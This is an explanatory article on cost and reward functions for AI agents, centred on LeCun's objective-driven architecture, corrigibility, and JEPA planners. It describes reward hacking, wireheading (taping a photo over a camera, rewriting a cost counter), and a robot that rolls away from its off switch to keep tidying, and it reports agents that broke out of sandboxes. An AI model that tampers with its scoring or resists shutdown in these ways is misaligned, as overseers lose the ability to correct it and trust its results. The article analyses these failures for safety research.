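# Intrinsic costs and rewards for steerable and corrigible AI agents

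## Agents that act to lower a cost

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. For many agents, designers write a fixed function, called an *intrinsic cost*, that scores how bad a state of affairs is for the agent, and the agent searches for actions that keep the score low. Designers can instead write a function that scores how good a state is, called a *reward*, and build the agent to raise the score. A reward is an intrinsic cost with the sign reversed, so an argument about one also applies to the other.

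The cost or reward function is usually a small part of the code, but it strongly influences what the agent does. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example of a program that learns a board game from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the two signs were swapped, the same training would produce an expert at losing. This influence makes a written objective look like a way to control the agent, and Yann LeCun, for example, has put an intrinsic cost at the centre of his architecture for autonomous agents.

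### A robot that tidies a room

Suppose a household robot's only job is to tidy a room. A camera films the room, software turns the picture into a list of objects and their positions, and the intrinsic cost is the number of toys on the floor according to that list. Sutton and Barto (2018) describe a similar robot in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook on agents that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the robot collects empty cans in an office. It gets one point per can and loses three whenever its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it.

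A robot's *policy* is the rule that determines what it does based on what it perceives. A policy can be as simple as a table (if a toy is in front, pick it up), or it can involve planning. To plan, the robot needs a *world model*, a learned part that predicts the next state from the present state and an action. Before it moves, the robot tries out sequences of actions in the model, adds up the cost of the predicted states for each sequence, and carries out the one with the lowest total cost.

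A robot can look only a limited number of steps ahead, and this can lead to bad choices. Suppose that ten toys lie on the floor, the cost of each step is the number of toys left after it, and the robot can foresee only two steps. It can clear one toy per step by hand, or spend two steps fetching a basket and then clear five toys per step. Over the first two steps, working by hand costs 9 + 8 = 17 and fetching the basket costs 10 + 10 = 20, so the robot starts picking up toys by hand. But if it fetched the basket first, it would clear the floor in four steps at a total cost of 10 + 10 + 5 + 0 = 25. Even if it goes straight for the basket after two steps by hand, the remaining steps add 8 + 8 + 3 + 0 = 19, for a total of 36.

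A *critic* repairs this. The critic is a learned part of the agent that predicts the intrinsic cost a state will lead to, here 5 for "ten toys, basket in hand" and 19 for "eight toys, no basket". Write *f* for the world model, *C* for the intrinsic cost and *V* for the critic. From its present state s₀ the robot predicts s₁ = f(s₀, a₁) and s₂ = f(s₁, a₂), and it picks the actions a₁ and a₂ that make

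C(s₁) + C(s₂) + V(s₂)

as small as possible. Sutton and Barto call the critic's job the value function. In their chapter *Introduction* they point out that reward is primary, since without it there would be nothing to predict, and yet agents mostly decide by value. Recharging earns the can-collecting robot nothing. With a low battery it may still be the best move, because of the cans that a charged robot can go on to find.

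### Three things called the goal

The "goal" of such a robot can mean the function its designers wrote, the motives it acquired in training, or the behaviour its designers wanted. These match in the toy example, but they can differ, and much of the literature on controlling agents is about how they differ.

*Reward hacking* occurs when an agent scores well on its objective as written while defeating the objective's purpose. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes or cover the mess with something it cannot see through. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. If a designer rewards the use of bleach because good cleaning tends to use a lot of it, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. *Open Questions in Creating Safe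 Open-ended AI* (2020) adds a robot vacuum that punctures its own bag to collect the same dirt again and again. These are thought experiments, but Amodei and colleagues also cite a real case in which a search procedure meant to evolve a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally addresses how common such failures should be. It compares the written reward, treated as a proxy, with a true reward that captures what the designers want. It calls the proxy unhackable if a change of policy that raises the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true score. If every possible policy is considered, including those that choose partly at random, two reward functions that rank policies differently meet this condition only when one of them is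 constant, meaning that it scores everything the same and so gives no guidance.

The result is less damning than it sounds, because its condition is very strict. A single pair of policies that the two functions rank in opposite orders breaks it, even if no real robot would adopt either. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition. It starts from a baseline policy, such as ordinary human driving for a car, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the baseline. By this standard, a tidying robot that leaves one sock behind is imperfect but not hacking its reward, while one that hides the toys under the carpet is hacking if the family was better off with the old way of tidying.

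*Goal misgeneralisation* is the gap between the written function and the motives the agent acquires. Even if the function is exactly right, the agent may still learn motives that fit it in training but depart from it in situations unlike the training examples (*out of distribution*). If the household robot trained only in homes where the toy box stood by the window, "put toys in the box" and "carry toys to the window" would earn the same score, so training could not separate them. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) reports a case of this kind, in which an agent that had learned to fetch a coin from a fixed place in a video game kept heading competently for the wrong place after the coin had moved.

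Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish this failure from incompetence. One of their agents had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know in advance, and it trained alongside a bot that visited them in the correct order. They then replaced the bot with one that used a wrong order. The agent followed it and accumulated negative reward, although it could see the reward and could still navigate the obstacles. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Only the first case counts as goal misgeneralisation, and it was the more harmful one, since an agent that stands still or acts at random usually scores around zero. An agent meets the definition if it has the abilities that the intended goal needs but behaves as if it had a different goal. It does not need to represent a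 goal internally, and "motives" is used here in the same limited sense.

More varied training can help. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward for apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which protected it but earned no reward. One agent was trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept gathering shields long after the monsters were gone, when it could have been gathering apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps. But the designers of a household robot may not know, as these researchers did, which situations are missing from the training.

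In an agent that plans, the critic is the natural place to look for this gap. Byrnes argues in *Reward Function Design* that far-sighted plans get their marks from the learned critic rather than from the written reward. The formula above shows why: *C* covers the two steps that the robot can foresee and *V* covers everything after them. The written function can correct the critic only once the robot has carried out a plan, and for some plans, such as one to edit the reward function, that is too late. Byrnes's favourite illustration is a person who refuses an addictive drug. The brain's reward system would rate the drug highly, the person's learned judgement rates it badly, and the judgement wins. (That the brain works by reinforcement learning is itself disputed, as Byrnes concedes.)

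*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if the part of an agent that scores plans is biased, a more accurate world model can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

The two gaps can be hard to tell apart. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) warns that a wrong goal may often look like a lack of ability in real-world settings, and asks whether some published examples from language models are simply failures of ability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the two gaps can also occur together, when designers write a flawed objective and the agent then generalises badly from it.

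### Taking orders and taking correction

An agent is *steerable* if humans can direct it to the task they choose. It is *corrigible* if it does not resist, and if possible helps, when humans correct it, change it or shut it down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) requires that a corrigible agent at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and that it not manipulate or deceive them. The agent must also tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even when it modifies itself or builds other agents, which must be corrigible too.

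A household robot can be steerable without being corrigible. Suppose it takes a new instruction whenever it is idle, and its cost is the amount of work that the instruction leaves undone. It accepts a different task each day without objecting. One day, while it is picking up toys, its owner reaches for the off switch. The robot's world model predicts that the floor will stay covered in toys if the owner succeeds, and that it will be cleared if the robot rolls out of reach. Rolling away therefore has the lower predicted cost. The robot's readiness to take new instructions doesn't count against this plan, because its current instruction is still to pick up the toys. A robot can also be corrigible without being steerable. If it lets anybody stop or reprogram it, but its cost can count only objects on the floor, it cannot learn from its owner to leave a half-built jigsaw where it is.

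The need for correction follows largely from the two gaps. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists three reasons why developers may have to change an agent's goal after deployment: they specified it wrongly, the agent misgeneralised from its training, or their own preferences have changed. But an agent with a fixed objective will judge the change by that objective. Soares and colleagues argue that if an agent maximises some quantity U, it has an incentive to stop its programmers from replacing U, even after learning that they meant it to maximise something else, because the replacement would lead to less U. The incentive remains even if the programmers intended a harmless goal, because, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) observes, it depends on the objective the agent actually acquired.

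This is a case of *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of very different goals to make the same means useful, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Stuart Russell's 2016 Scientific American article, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, gives the best-known example. A robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, even though nobody programmed it to value its existence, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to answer some commentators' claim that a machine would resist being switched off only if its makers gave it a drive for self-preservation.

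The argument applies only if the agent represents the switch in its world model, understands what pressing it does, and can act to stop someone from pressing it. A robot that looks two steps ahead and knows only about toys and baskets meets none of these conditions. Soares and colleagues likewise expect trouble only from agents with enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider such options, and they add that it is easy to program simple agents to shut down.

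### Acting on the score itself

The household robot can also reach a cost of zero without tidying, by *wireheading*, which means obtaining a good score by acting on the machinery that produces it. In *input tampering*, the agent changes the output of the sensors or the perception software. For example, the robot could tape a photograph of a clean floor over its camera, so that the count of toys drops to zero although the toys are still there. In *reward-function tampering*, the agent changes the code or weights that compute the score, for instance by rewriting the counter so that it always returns zero. Byrnes classes wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, and the robot that closes its eyes is an example of both.

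Sutton and Barto's textbook excludes part of the problem by definition. It counts everything that an agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including a robot's sensors. It also places the computation of reward there, because reward defines the task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This is a reasonable convention for stating learning problems, but a physical robot computes its score somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent with a wide enough range of actions could reach that hardware. Whether it would have any reason to do so depends on how the designers define the objective. A cost that the robot computes from its own camera image is an obvious candidate for causing this problem.

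Designers who propose an objective for such an agent therefore have to ask whether humans can point the objective where they want, whether the agent will let them change it, and whether it rewards the agent for perceiving falsely.

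## The cost module in LeCun's architecture

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes a complete design for agents that act to lower an intrinsic cost. These agents are driven by built-in objectives instead of hard-wired programs, outside supervision or outside rewards. Yann LeCun calls the text a position paper and says that almost all of its ideas have appeared elsewhere and that making them work together will probably take many years. The planners that researchers have built so far follow only parts of the design.

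### The six parts of the agent

LeCun divides the agent into six modules: perception, a world model, a cost module, a short-term memory, an actor and a configurator.

The perception module estimates the state of the world from sensor readings. The tidying robot worked from a readable list of toys and positions, but LeCun's agent uses a *latent representation*, a list of numbers that encodes what it perceives. The agent learns this encoding from data, so no designer decides what each number stands for.

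The world model predicts how those numbers will change if the agent takes a given action. It also fills in what the sensors miss, such as a ball that has rolled behind the sofa. LeCun's version, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts a representation of what comes next rather than every pixel. A robot that nudges a ball needs to predict where the ball will stop, but can ignore how the light will flicker on the carpet. Because the world is only partly predictable, the model must also be able to produce several plausible futures for the same action.

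The cost module turns a state into a single number, which LeCun calls the energy and describes as the agent's "discomfort". It contains the intrinsic cost and the critic. The short-term memory stores states and their costs, the actor searches for good action sequences, and the configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

LeCun wants every module to be *differentiable*, meaning that the agent can calculate how a small change in a module's input would change its output. The robot can then work backwards from the predicted cost to improve its plan. If moving its arm slightly to the left would lower the cost, it adjusts the plan that way. In most reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the environment, and the agent has to try an action to find out its reward. LeCun considers this slow and potentially dangerous. His agent has the cost function built in and can test actions in its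 world model first.

### What the cost module adds up

For a state s, the cost module computes

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost and TC, the "trainable cost", is the critic. (C here is the whole cost. In the formula for the robot that looks two steps ahead, C stood for the intrinsic cost alone and V for the critic.) Both parts are weighted sums:

IC(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ ICᵢ(s)

TC(s) = Σⱼ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

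Each ICᵢ is a built-in drive, and each TCⱼ is a learned term, such as one for a subgoal. The configurator sets the weights uᵢ and vⱼ.

Suppose the tidying robot has two drives. IC₁ is the number of toys on the floor, and IC₂ is how far the battery is below full, from 0 to 1. If the robot goes on tidying, it will reach a state with four toys on the floor and a battery shortfall of 0.6. If it recharges, it will reach a state with six toys on the floor and no shortfall. With weights u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 2, the cost of tidying is 4 + 1.2 = 5.2 and the cost of recharging is 6, so the robot tidies. If the configurator raises u₂ to 5 and leaves both drive functions unchanged, the cost of tidying rises to 4 + 3 = 7 and the cost of recharging stays at 6, so the robot recharges.

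The critic learns from the memory, where the intrinsic cost module stores the time τ, the state at that time and the intrinsic cost of that state. To train the critic, the agent retrieves an old state together with the intrinsic cost from δ moments later, and adjusts the critic to reduce

‖IC(s at time τ + δ) − TC(s at time τ)‖²

Suppose the robot stood among ten toys at noon, holding the basket, and the intrinsic cost a minute later was 5. If the critic predicts 8 from the noon state, the squared error is 9, and training adjusts the critic to predict a lower cost. LeCun presents this as the simplest case and also allows for critics that predict a discounted total of future costs. The stored states can include ones the robot has only imagined while planning. This gives the critic far more to learn from, but the critic can also learn the world model's mistakes.

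### One planning episode

An episode of planning runs in seven steps:

1. The perception module encodes the camera picture as a state s[0], and the cost module computes and stores the cost of that state.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, such as rolling to the sofa, grasping a ball and dropping it in the box.
3. The world model predicts the states s[1], s[2], …, s[T] that these actions would lead to.
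4. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores: F = Σₜ C(s[t]), with t running from 1 to T.
5. The actor changes the sequence so as to lower F, and the agent repeats the simulation and the scoring until it has settled on a cheap plan.
6. The robot carries out the first action of the plan, or the first few, and then starts a new episode from a fresh picture.
7. The memory stores the states and their costs, from which the critic can learn later.

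Engineers call this procedure model-predictive control, and LeCun traces the use of such predictive models in control back to the 1950s. His addition is to have the agent learn the world model and part of the cost. Step 6 makes the robot tolerant of small errors because the robot looks again before committing to the rest of the plan. Step 5 can fail if small changes in an action cause jumps in the cost, or if the robot has to choose between distinct options. In those cases, following the slope of the cost may not lead to a better plan, and the actor has to use another method, such as searching a tree of possibilities.

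Planning takes a lot of computation, and the agent can plan only one complex task at a time because it has only one world model. LeCun therefore adds a faster mode. The agent trains a policy to imitate the actions that planning produced, and the policy then picks actions directly from the perceived state, as a practised driver changes gear without thinking. In this mode the agent uses neither the world model nor the cost before it acts. A safety term in the cost can influence the policy during training, but it cannot block an action when the agent meets a new situation.

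### Drives that nobody may change

LeCun prefers writing an objective to programming behaviour because an objective is simpler to engineer and lets the agent adapt when conditions change. He sketches an objective made up of drives modelled on those of animals. "Pain" covers excessive force on the robot's body and dangerous electrical, chemical or thermal surroundings, and "hunger" covers low energy reserves. A legged robot could have a drive to stand up and walk. Curiosity would lower the cost in new situations, and another drive would lower it when the robot's actions have a visible effect, so that the world model trains on varied experience. Social drives would make human company, interaction and praise rewarding. They would also lower the cost when the robot perceives joy in people nearby and raise it when people are in pain, which LeCun likens to empathy. The cost would also rise when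 the robot handles dangerous tools.

LeCun describes these drives in words, without formulas, and some would be much harder to formalize than others. A voltmeter can measure the charge in a battery, but no sensor measures joy, so the perception module has to infer it from faces and voices and pass the result on in a learned code. The empathy term would thus be a fixed function of a learned input. If further training changes the code, the function's inputs will mean something different, so the intrinsic cost can respond to different things even though it is frozen. LeCun's design even lets gradients of the cost flow back into the perception module.

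LeCun says the intrinsic cost "must be immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)", to prevent a collapse of behaviour or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviour. An immutable cost would also rule out reward-function tampering. But stating this requirement doesn't enforce it, so designers would still have to keep the robot away from the code and hardware that compute the cost.

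The rule also prevents people from correcting the robot. Suppose its makers defined a toy as any small, colourful object, and it keeps putting the family's medicine in the toy box. An immutable cost ensures that this error will not grow, but it also stops anyone from fixing it. A narrower reading of LeCun's rule would ban changes only while the robot is in service, so the manufacturer could install a new cost module in the workshop. But the robot's current cost would still determine whether it cooperates with the installation. The argument of Soares and colleagues implies that it would have an incentive to resist, and locking the cost function does not remove that incentive.

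### The configurator

Because the intrinsic cost is closed, the configurator has to steer the agent. LeCun writes that its most important function is perhaps to set subgoals and configure the cost module for them, which it can do by changing the weights. For the critic, he also imagines a more flexible option, a learned network that takes a description of a desired condition, such as a nut sitting on a screw, and measures how far the world is from it. The configurator would then specify new tasks mainly through the critic. LeCun wants adjustments to the intrinsic cost kept simple for safety, because complex ones could make the basic drives hard to control, including the terms that act as guardrails.

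Even simple weights leave a gap in the rule of immutability, because the configurator can change the weights uᵢ even though the functions ICᵢ are fixed. If it sets a guardrail's weight to zero, the module still computes the guardrail's value, but that value no longer affects any plan. The drives are therefore guaranteed to keep affecting plans only if the configurator's control over the weights is limited, and LeCun's chapter on the configurator sets no such limits. A designer could add one, such as a minimum weight for every safety term.

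LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of his proposal and leaves open how it could learn to break a complex task into subgoals. It is also unclear who sets the configurator's task. His chapter on the module assumes that there is a task at hand and says its inputs come from the agent's other modules, but doesn't describe how a human instruction would reach it. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a summary from the company where he then worked, likewise starts from "a task to be executed".

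Whether the agent is steerable depends on how designers fill this gap. If people set the weights and subgoals directly, they can point the robot at any task that its cost terms can express. But designers could also train the configurator to lower the intrinsic cost over the long run, which LeCun calls the agent's ultimate goal. The robot would then have reason to follow an instruction only to the extent that doing so lowers that cost, for example because its owner praises it afterwards. If the owner tells it to stay in a cupboard for a week, with no company, no praise and nothing new to see, obeying would raise the cost from most of the social and exploratory drives in LeCun's list.

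### Task objectives and guardrails

LeCun later presented a simpler version under the name "objective-driven AI". LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a lecture at Harvard University, separates two kinds of objective. A *task objective* measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal. A *guardrail objective* is an immutable term that is there to ensure safety. The planner applies the task objective to the final state and the guardrails to every state along the way. For a plan of n steps with one guardrail G of weight w, it looks for the actions that minimise

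Task(s[n]) + w · (G(s[1]) + G(s[2]) + … + G(s[n]))

The guardrail has to apply at every step because a robot can knock over a toddler on its way to the toy box and still leave the floor tidy.

The slides extend this to plans at several levels of detail. In LeCun's example, a man in his office at New York University wants to be in Paris. At the top level, the cost is the distance to Paris, and the plan is to get to the airport and catch a plane. Reaching the airport is the task for the level below, where the cost is the distance to the airport and the plan is to go down to the street and take a taxi. Guardrails apply at every level. Where the world is uncertain, the planner can prepare for the average case or the worst case.

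This version removes part of the tension in the 2022 paper, because people can replace the task as often as they like and only the guardrails are permanent. The guardrails would protect the medicine from a badly written task, but if a guardrail were itself badly written, the medicine would be at risk and people couldn't correct the mistake.

LeCun concludes that such systems are steerable and controllable because they "must satisfy objectives", and that guardrails "can make them safe by construction". By contrast, he thinks nobody can make large language models reliably factual or non-toxic, because they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. He argues that if each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, this probability is 37% for 100 tokens and less than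 1% for 500.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that later text never repairs an earlier error. It has also held up poorly. The 2024 slides list mathematics among the things language models are not good for. By October 2026, LeCun was telling an audience in Seoul that the language-model approach excels at coding and mathematics, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). Answers in both fields are often long, and a single wrong step can ruin them.

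The stronger part of LeCun's argument does not depend on the calculation. Fine-tuning trains a language model to behave in certain ways, but that behavior can fail on an unfamiliar prompt. A planner scores the predicted consequences of every plan against the guardrail before acting, however the user words the request. Designers can also inspect the scoring function.

But this makes the agent only as safe as the scores. If the guardrail leaves out some kind of harm, or the world model fails to foresee it, the guardrail won't penalise plans that cause it. Searching for low-cost plans makes the second problem worse, because the search tends to find plans that the world model is too optimistic about. For example, if the model underestimates how quickly a toddler can step sideways, the shortest route past the child will look both quick and safe, and the robot will favour it. LeCun lists planning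 with inaccurate world models and learning cost modules from observed behaviour among the problems still to solve.

LeCun proposes getting the objectives right by trial and error in *sandboxes*, closed test environments from which a system should not be able to affect anything outside. He compares this to law-making, through which societies already design objectives for people and for "superhuman entities". The comparison suits the task objectives better than the guardrails. Legislators can amend a law that turns out badly, and trial and error needs the same freedom, so the guardrails could become immutable only after testing ends. Any mistake that the tests missed would then stay in the agent.

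### How heavy a guardrail has to be

Adding a guardrail to a task cost also raises the question of how much each should count. Suppose the robot compares two plans for clearing the room. Plan A takes the short route, which leaves a task cost of 2 but brings the robot too close to a toddler, a guardrail violation of 0.3. Plan B goes the long way round, leaves a task cost of 4 and violates nothing. With a guardrail weight of 5 the totals are

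Plan A: 2 + 5 × 0.3 = 3.5

Plan B: 4 + 5 × 0 = 4

and the planner picks A. It has not malfunctioned or tampered with anything. The guardrail did its job and plan A paid the penalty, but the penalty was smaller than the gain. Plan B wins only if 2 + 0.3w is greater than 4, which means a weight above 6.67.

A larger weight doesn't remove the problem. With a weight of 10, plan A costs 5 and loses to plan B. But a third plan that clears the floor completely, with a task cost of 0 and the same violation of 0.3, would cost 3 and beat plan B. In general, the planner accepts a violation whenever the task gain is larger than the weight times the violation. To choose a safe weight, the designers would need to know the largest gain any future task could offer, and they don't know this when the agent takes new tasks from its users. If urgency enters the sum as a larger weight on the task, a user who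 describes a job as extremely urgent may in effect be weakening the guardrail.

A hard constraint avoids the trade because the planner first discards every plan with a violation and then picks the lowest-cost plan that remains, which is plan B. In a home with a toddler, though, almost every movement carries some risk of contact, so a planner that allowed no predicted risk would discard every plan that involves moving. The designers therefore have to decide how much risk to allow and what the robot should do when no plan stays below that level. Standing still is a natural choice for a tidying robot but a poor one for a car on a motorway. LeCun's slides describe the planner as minimising its objectives and also as having to satisfy them. Minimising a weighted sum, as in the 2022 formulas, does not guarantee that the plan satisfies them, so the claim of safety by construction holds only if the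 architecture has hard constraints, or at least weights that the configurator cannot lower.

### LeCun's case since 2025

In August 2025 LeCun called on developers to hardwire empathy and submission to humans into AI systems. His 2022 list of drives included empathy and rewards for company and praise, but no term for obedience. If disobeying its owner raised the robot's cost by more than an untidy floor does, rolling out of reach of the off switch would no longer be the lower-cost plan. To write an obedience term, designers would need a function that recognises a command and a refusal in the robot's latent representation, and they would have to decide whose commands count when two people disagree. Steven Byrnes doubts that drives of this kind would make an agent controllable, while LeCun holds that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate.

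LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) to build systems around world models. The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes the company's aim of building systems that understand the world, remember, reason and plan, "and are controllable and safe". The wording closely follows a list in LeCun's 2024 slides, which adds that safety should come from design, not fine-tuning. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion and plans applications in fields including industrial process control, robotics and health care. At the VivaTech conference in June 2026, LeCun said this would not happen next year.

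LeCun has dismissed the idea that recent incidents with language-model agents are a warning about control. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about OpenAI's agents, which hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he replied, and he blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He may be right about the sandboxes, but his explanation raises problems for his own programme. If the agents broke into another company's systems while doing exactly what people had asked, their task did not rule out the harm, and LeCun's guardrails would have to. He proposes to get those guardrails right by testing agents in sandboxes, which failed to contain the agents in this case.

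In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun argued that an agent needs a world model to be safe. The Korea Times quotes him as saying that a system must be able "to predict the consequences of its own actions", since otherwise nobody could make sure that it will act properly or safely. A guardrail on future states does require predicting those states, but accurate prediction also helps an agent pursue a wrong objective.

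Two other reports of the Seoul event differ in emphasis on how far present methods can go. In the Korean report, 박's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026), LeCun says that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards developing AI is safer than building jets. In the Chinese report, 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), he says that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain a model completely, and that objective-driven systems could do better by checking safety constraints before they act. The statements are compatible if fine-tuning helps but is not enough. He conceded that building such checks is not simple, but he thinks engineers can do it. The comparison with jets assumes that engineers already have a working system to test, and 金融界 notes that nobody has yet shown that world models can predict and plan reliably in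 complex real surroundings.

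## How working systems specify the objective

The planners researchers have built on LeCun's ideas leave out most of the drives he lists. Their objective is usually an image of the desired result. Guardrails, where they exist, come from networks trained on examples of failure.

### A picture as the goal

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, 2025) describes a robot planner built at Meta. The team first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict a representation of the missing parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The model predicts the representation of the next video frame from that of the current frame, the gripper's position and a movement command. The robot videos had no rewards or task labels and included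 failed attempts.

To give the arm a task, a person supplies a photograph of the finished result. The encoder turns the photograph into a representation z_goal. For each candidate sequence of movements, the world model predicts the representation ẑ that the arm would see at the end, and the cost is

‖ẑ − z_goal‖₁

which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. If the lists were (2, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 3), the cost would be 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. The real lists have about 360,000 entries each.

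The planner searches by sampling. In a timed comparison, it drew 800 random candidate movements, used the world model to predict the outcome of each, and kept those with the lowest cost. It then drew new candidates from a distribution fitted to those, and repeated this for ten rounds. The arm carried out the resulting movement, and the planner started again from a new picture. Each movement took 16 seconds of computation, and the planner looked only one movement ahead.

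Assran and colleagues tested the arm in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded demonstrations and also accepts goal pictures. The average success rates were:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
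| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The figures are rough, since the arm did better at picking up and placing the cup than at just grasping it. For the longer pick-and-place tasks, people also supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of the object near its destination, and the planner moved on to the next picture after a fixed number of steps. People therefore chose the subgoals, a role LeCun assigns to the configurator.

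The arm is steerable in a limited sense, because a new photograph gives it a new task without any retraining. But the photograph shows the whole scene, and the cost counts every difference that the encoder registers. If the owner of a tidying robot photographed the clean room with the curtains open, the robot could lower its cost in the evening by opening them. A photograph also does not specify what the robot should avoid while reaching the goal, and V-JEPA 2-AC has only the task half of LeCun's objective, with no guardrails. Assran and colleagues list the need for visual goals as a limitation and suggest connecting the world model to a language model so that people could state tasks in words.

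The experiments provide no evidence about corrigibility, because the arm can't foresee being switched off.

### How good a guide the distance is

V-JEPA 2-AC's cost is a distance whose formula was chosen by hand, but training determined what the distance measures. Later studies have examined how well this kind of cost guides a planner.

*What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang et al., 2025) varied the parts of these planners one at a time and found that a model can accurately predict the effects of many actions and still fail at the task. One reason is that the distance is too coarse near the goal. An arm that relied only on its camera got close to the target and then oscillated, because the last small movements hardly changed the representation. Adding measurements of the arm's own position helped.

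Their results also bear on LeCun's wish for differentiable modules. Following the slope of the cost worked well on simple simulated arm tasks. It did very poorly on navigation tasks, because the planner got stuck where every small change raised the cost even though a much better plan existed. The sampling method that V-JEPA 2-AC uses, which ignores the slope, did best overall.

The model with the best combination of parts succeeded 79% of the time on a task of getting past a wall, compared with 64% for DINO-WM, an earlier planner of the same family. In a simulated kitchen that it had not trained on, it reached the target in 25% of attempts and placed an object correctly in 31%, compared with 19% and 22% for DINO-WM.

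A planner can also lower the predicted cost without getting closer to the goal. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *CriticJEPA*, using a simulated maze and a planner that follows the slope of the cost. They stopped the planner at 720 points, carried out its plans from the same simulator state, and compared the predicted distance to the goal with the real one. The real distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0 (in units of the learned representation) during the first 10 rounds of optimisation, but was 23.4 after 90 rounds. The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap between the two nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

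The same world model was still useful for comparing plans that had not been optimised against it. It picked the best of eight action sequences recorded in the training data 27% of the time, but the best of eight results of the long search only 12% of the time, when chance would give 12.5%. So Liu and colleagues trained a second network to propose plans like those in the recordings, and used the world model mainly to choose among them. Choosing from 100 proposals without any optimisation left a real distance of 20.2, lower than the search achieved at any stage they tested.

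The original planner was also inconsistent, so an owner who repeated an instruction couldn't count on the same result. It solved 72% of 50 maze tasks on average, but 48% of the tasks had different outcomes across three runs that differed only in their random starting actions.

Other work changes the representation itself. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, warn that distances in the representation may fail to reflect how close an outcome is to the goal, and report more successful planning after reshaping the representation. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes a related failure in which the encoder omits physical information that the planner needs. If the tidying robot's representation left out the toddler's position, no cost term computed from it could protect the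 toddler. The paper proposes training the encoder to predict physical quantities as well, which also lets the planner apply explicit physical rules where designers have them.

Another remedy is to learn the distance from experience. Two points on either side of a maze wall may look close but be a long walk apart. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) therefore trains a network to estimate how far apart two states are in time, and uses the estimate as the planning cost on tasks where the route matters. On object-handling tasks it keeps the ordinary distance, but the training still improves the representation, and success on a cube task is 14.2 percentage points higher than with an earlier planner. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) similarly finds that training the representation to act as a value function gives better plans than training it only to predict.

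These methods reintroduce the critic, because an estimate of the time left to the goal is a prediction of future cost. They also give designers less control over the objective. LeCun's argument that designers can inspect the scoring function applies only weakly when that function is a distance between two lists of 360,000 learned numbers.

### Guardrails learned from failures

Many harms, such as a spilled drink or a toppled stack of plates, are easy to recognise in a picture but hard to write down as a formula. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, train a network to recognise them. Their *latent safety filter* is a separate part of the robot that checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any that would lead to failure.

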